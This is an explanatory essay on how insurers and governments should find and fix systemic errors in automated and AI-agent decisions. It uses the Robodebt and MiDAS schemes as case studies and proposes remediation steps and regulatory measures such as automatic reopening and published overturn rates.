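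Legal limits on using AI agents in appeals are uneven. Employer health plans in the United States must use a different decision-maker on appeal, and Colorado's August draft would bar automated decision technology from assisting in a human review. For property claims, no general American rule stops an insurer from letting the same agent decide both the claim and the appeal. If the agent relies on the same wrong weather record both times, the appeal will not correct the error.

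An insurer could still let an agent collect missing documents and grant clear appeals, while a person who did not handle the original claim decides the rest. It could also have the agent group appeals by cause, so that forty letters about the same weather station go to the person who can stop the agent instead of to forty handlers.

KFF expects AI to reduce administrative errors that cause improper denials and to help patients appeal, but warns that federal oversight may be difficult. Preventing the errors would help more people than making appeals easier. Even if tools that draft appeals raised the appeal rate to 50%, and 80% of appeals still succeeded, 600 of the 1,000 wrong denials would remain.

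### Robodebt

Two government systems, neither of which used an AI agent, show what happens when an organisation waits for people to complain about a fault that affects everyone.

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to tell people they had been overpaid welfare benefits and had to repay the excess. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only a yearly total. Unless people supplied payslips, which could be years old, the system divided their yearly income by 26 and used the result as their income for each fortnight.

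Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. The system would average her income to A$1,000 a fortnight across the whole year, including the 13 fortnights in which she earned nothing. It would then flag her for under-reporting her income and bill her for benefits she was entitled to.

Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging income this way would be unlawful without new legislation. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that the government could not base a debt on it. An appeal would have risked a binding ruling. The government did not appeal, and it kept using the method for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people could not easily find Carney's reasoning.

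The government conceded the point in court only in November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, a welfare recipient. In May 2020 it announced refunds, most of which it could pay without an application. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

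### MiDAS

Michigan introduced MiDAS in October 2013 to detect fraud in unemployment benefits. Around the same time, the state's unemployment agency cut about a third of its staff. MiDAS compared claimants' records with employers' records and treated mismatches as possible fraud. It sometimes spread a worker's wages evenly over a quarter, much as Robodebt did over a year.

The system then sent the person a questionnaire, often through an online account she no longer checked. If she did not reply within ten days, the system could determine that she had committed fraud. She would then have to repay the benefit, plus a penalty of four times that amount and 12% interest. Someone who had received $1,000 could owe $5,000 before interest.

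The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in 2015 and finished reviewing the old ones in August 2017. It examined 62,784 findings and reversed about 70% of them. Of the findings the computer had made alone, 85% were wrong, and even where staff had played some part, 44% were wrong.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | About 433,000 people | About 44,000 reversed findings |
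| Main causes | Averaged income; people had to disprove the debt | Mismatched records and averaged wages; silence counted as guilt |
| Time to remedy | Refunds began about five years after the start | The review ended almost four years after the start |
| Money returned | About A$751 million | About $21 million |
| Further compensation | A$112 million in the 2021 settlement, including legal costs; another A$475 million agreed in 2025 | A $20 million settlement, which a court approved in 2024 |

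A refund years later does not repair all the harm from a false debt. Some people in Michigan had gone bankrupt by the time the agency cleared them. Claimants also had to litigate until 2022 before the state's supreme court ruled that they could seek damages, so the settlement came more than a decade after MiDAS started.

### What carries over to agents

Robodebt and MiDAS applied fixed rules, so once officials admitted the fault, they could search for everyone the rule had affected. An agent's mistakes are harder to correct because it may misread a clause in some claims and apply it properly in others that look almost the same. Without a log of which documents the agent used, nobody can produce a complete list of the affected claims.

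The same organisational failures could easily happen with an agent. Both governments made affected people prove the system was wrong, using records they might not have. An insurer does something similar if its agent refuses a claim whenever a customer fails to answer an automated request for receipts. A claims handler who pays three customers but leaves the agent unchanged repeats what the Australian government did after Carney's ruling.

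Errors in insurance and hiring are also less visible than Robodebt's were. Robodebt sent unexpected bills to hundreds of thousands of people, and bills on that scale attract journalists and lawyers. An agent that wrongly refuses claims or applications takes away nothing people already had, and many will assume that the decision was correct.

### Reopening every affected case

Suppose Laura's insurer discovers that its agent has been checking the wrong weather station. A proper correction would go like this:

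1. **Stop the fault.** Staff take over refusals of food claims, and the insurer preserves all the logs.
2. **Find the start date.** The insurer traces the fault back to its first appearance, not to the first complaint.
3. **List every affected claim.** The list includes customers who never complained, those who gave up halfway, and those whom the insurer paid too little.
4. **Decide each claim again.** The insurer uses the right station's records and does not ask customers to apply. If it no longer has the evidence to justify a refusal, it pays.
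5. **Repay in full.** It adds interest and any costs the error caused, such as a bank charge.
6. **Correct the record elsewhere.** If the insurer told a fraud database or another company about the refusal, it sends a correction.
7. **Report the result.** It tells the customers what happened, and gives the regulator the number of claims, the amount repaid and the number of people it could not find.

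If the refusal relied only on the weather record, a computer can do most of step 4, but people need to handle harder cases. At six minutes per file, 1,000 claims would take one person 100 hours, or about two and a half weeks. The insurer should start with the customers who lost the most. A health insurer should start with patients still waiting for treatment.

The payments are the larger cost. If the 1,000 customers each lost AUD 250, the insurer owes them AUD 250,000. If it waits for appeals, and 1% of customers appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, it pays only AUD 2,000 and keeps AUD 248,000 that it owes to customers. The head of claims, whose budget covers the payments, should therefore not decide whether to reopen the cases.

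In guidance available since 2022, the Australian financial regulator, ASIC, says it expects insurers and other licensed firms to correct past decisions on their own initiative. It tells them to make assumptions in the customer's favour where records are missing. Most of the AI laws covered here give rights to the person who asks, and none of the American ones expressly requires a deployer to look for other people with the same problem.

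Employers have a harder task because they cannot give 900 people the same job. They can rerun the ranking without the fault and offer the applicants who would have reached the shortlist an interview for the next suitable vacancy. When iTutorGroup settled the case over its age filter, it also agreed to invite more than 200 rejected applicants to apply again. By then the company had stopped hiring tutors in the United States, so the invitation was worth little.

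### Proposals for catching what appeals miss

**Automatic reopening.** Lawmakers could require companies to search for similar cases whenever an appeal reveals a fault in the agent or its data. The duty could exclude appeals that succeeded because of new evidence, and it could let a company stop if a first search finds no pattern. These limits would address the usual objection that companies would have to reopen old files over every small mistake. The search might take an afternoon with good logs but much longer with poor ones, which gives companies a reason to keep good logs. The duty should also have a time limit, since neither companies nor customers can reconstruct a decision from 15 years ago.

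Laura could take her complaint to an ombudsman, the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, which is free for customers and can make a decision that binds the insurer. It must also look for systemic problems behind individual complaints and report serious ones to regulators. This is an advantage over a court, which would normally decide only Laura's case. But an ombudsman learns of a fault only if somebody complains, and a full investigation can take months. The authority generally charges insurers for complaints, and its fee for a large insurer can exceed AUD 250. That encourages insurers to settle quickly, but it can also hide a pattern of faults from the people who should be looking for it.

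**Published overturn rates.** KFF reports that a federal rule required marketplace insurers to publish figures on their approval requests by the end of March 2026, and that the government is collecting Medicare Advantage figures by plan and service this year as a test, which it expects to extend to all plans in 2027. This detail should help, since an average can hide a service whose denials are nearly always overturned on appeal. But an insurer can lower its overturn rate by rejecting more appeals, as Insurer B did. Insurers should therefore have to publish the number of appeals and the error rate from a random sample of all their denials alongside the overturn rate. The figures should also separate decisions that an agent recommended from those that staff made alone.

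**Suspending the outcome during an appeal.** Thornhill asked Colorado to protect people from avoidable harm while a review is pending. Suspending the outcome works best when someone stands to lose what she already has, such as a nursing home place or a lease. The company bears the cost of the delay, which gives it a reason to decide quickly. Suspension could attract weak appeals from people who want more time, so a short deadline for the reviewer is better than an open-ended pause. It helps much less when someone has asked for something new. If an insurer has refused to pay for an operation, suspending the refusal does not get the patient into surgery, so she needs a decision within days.
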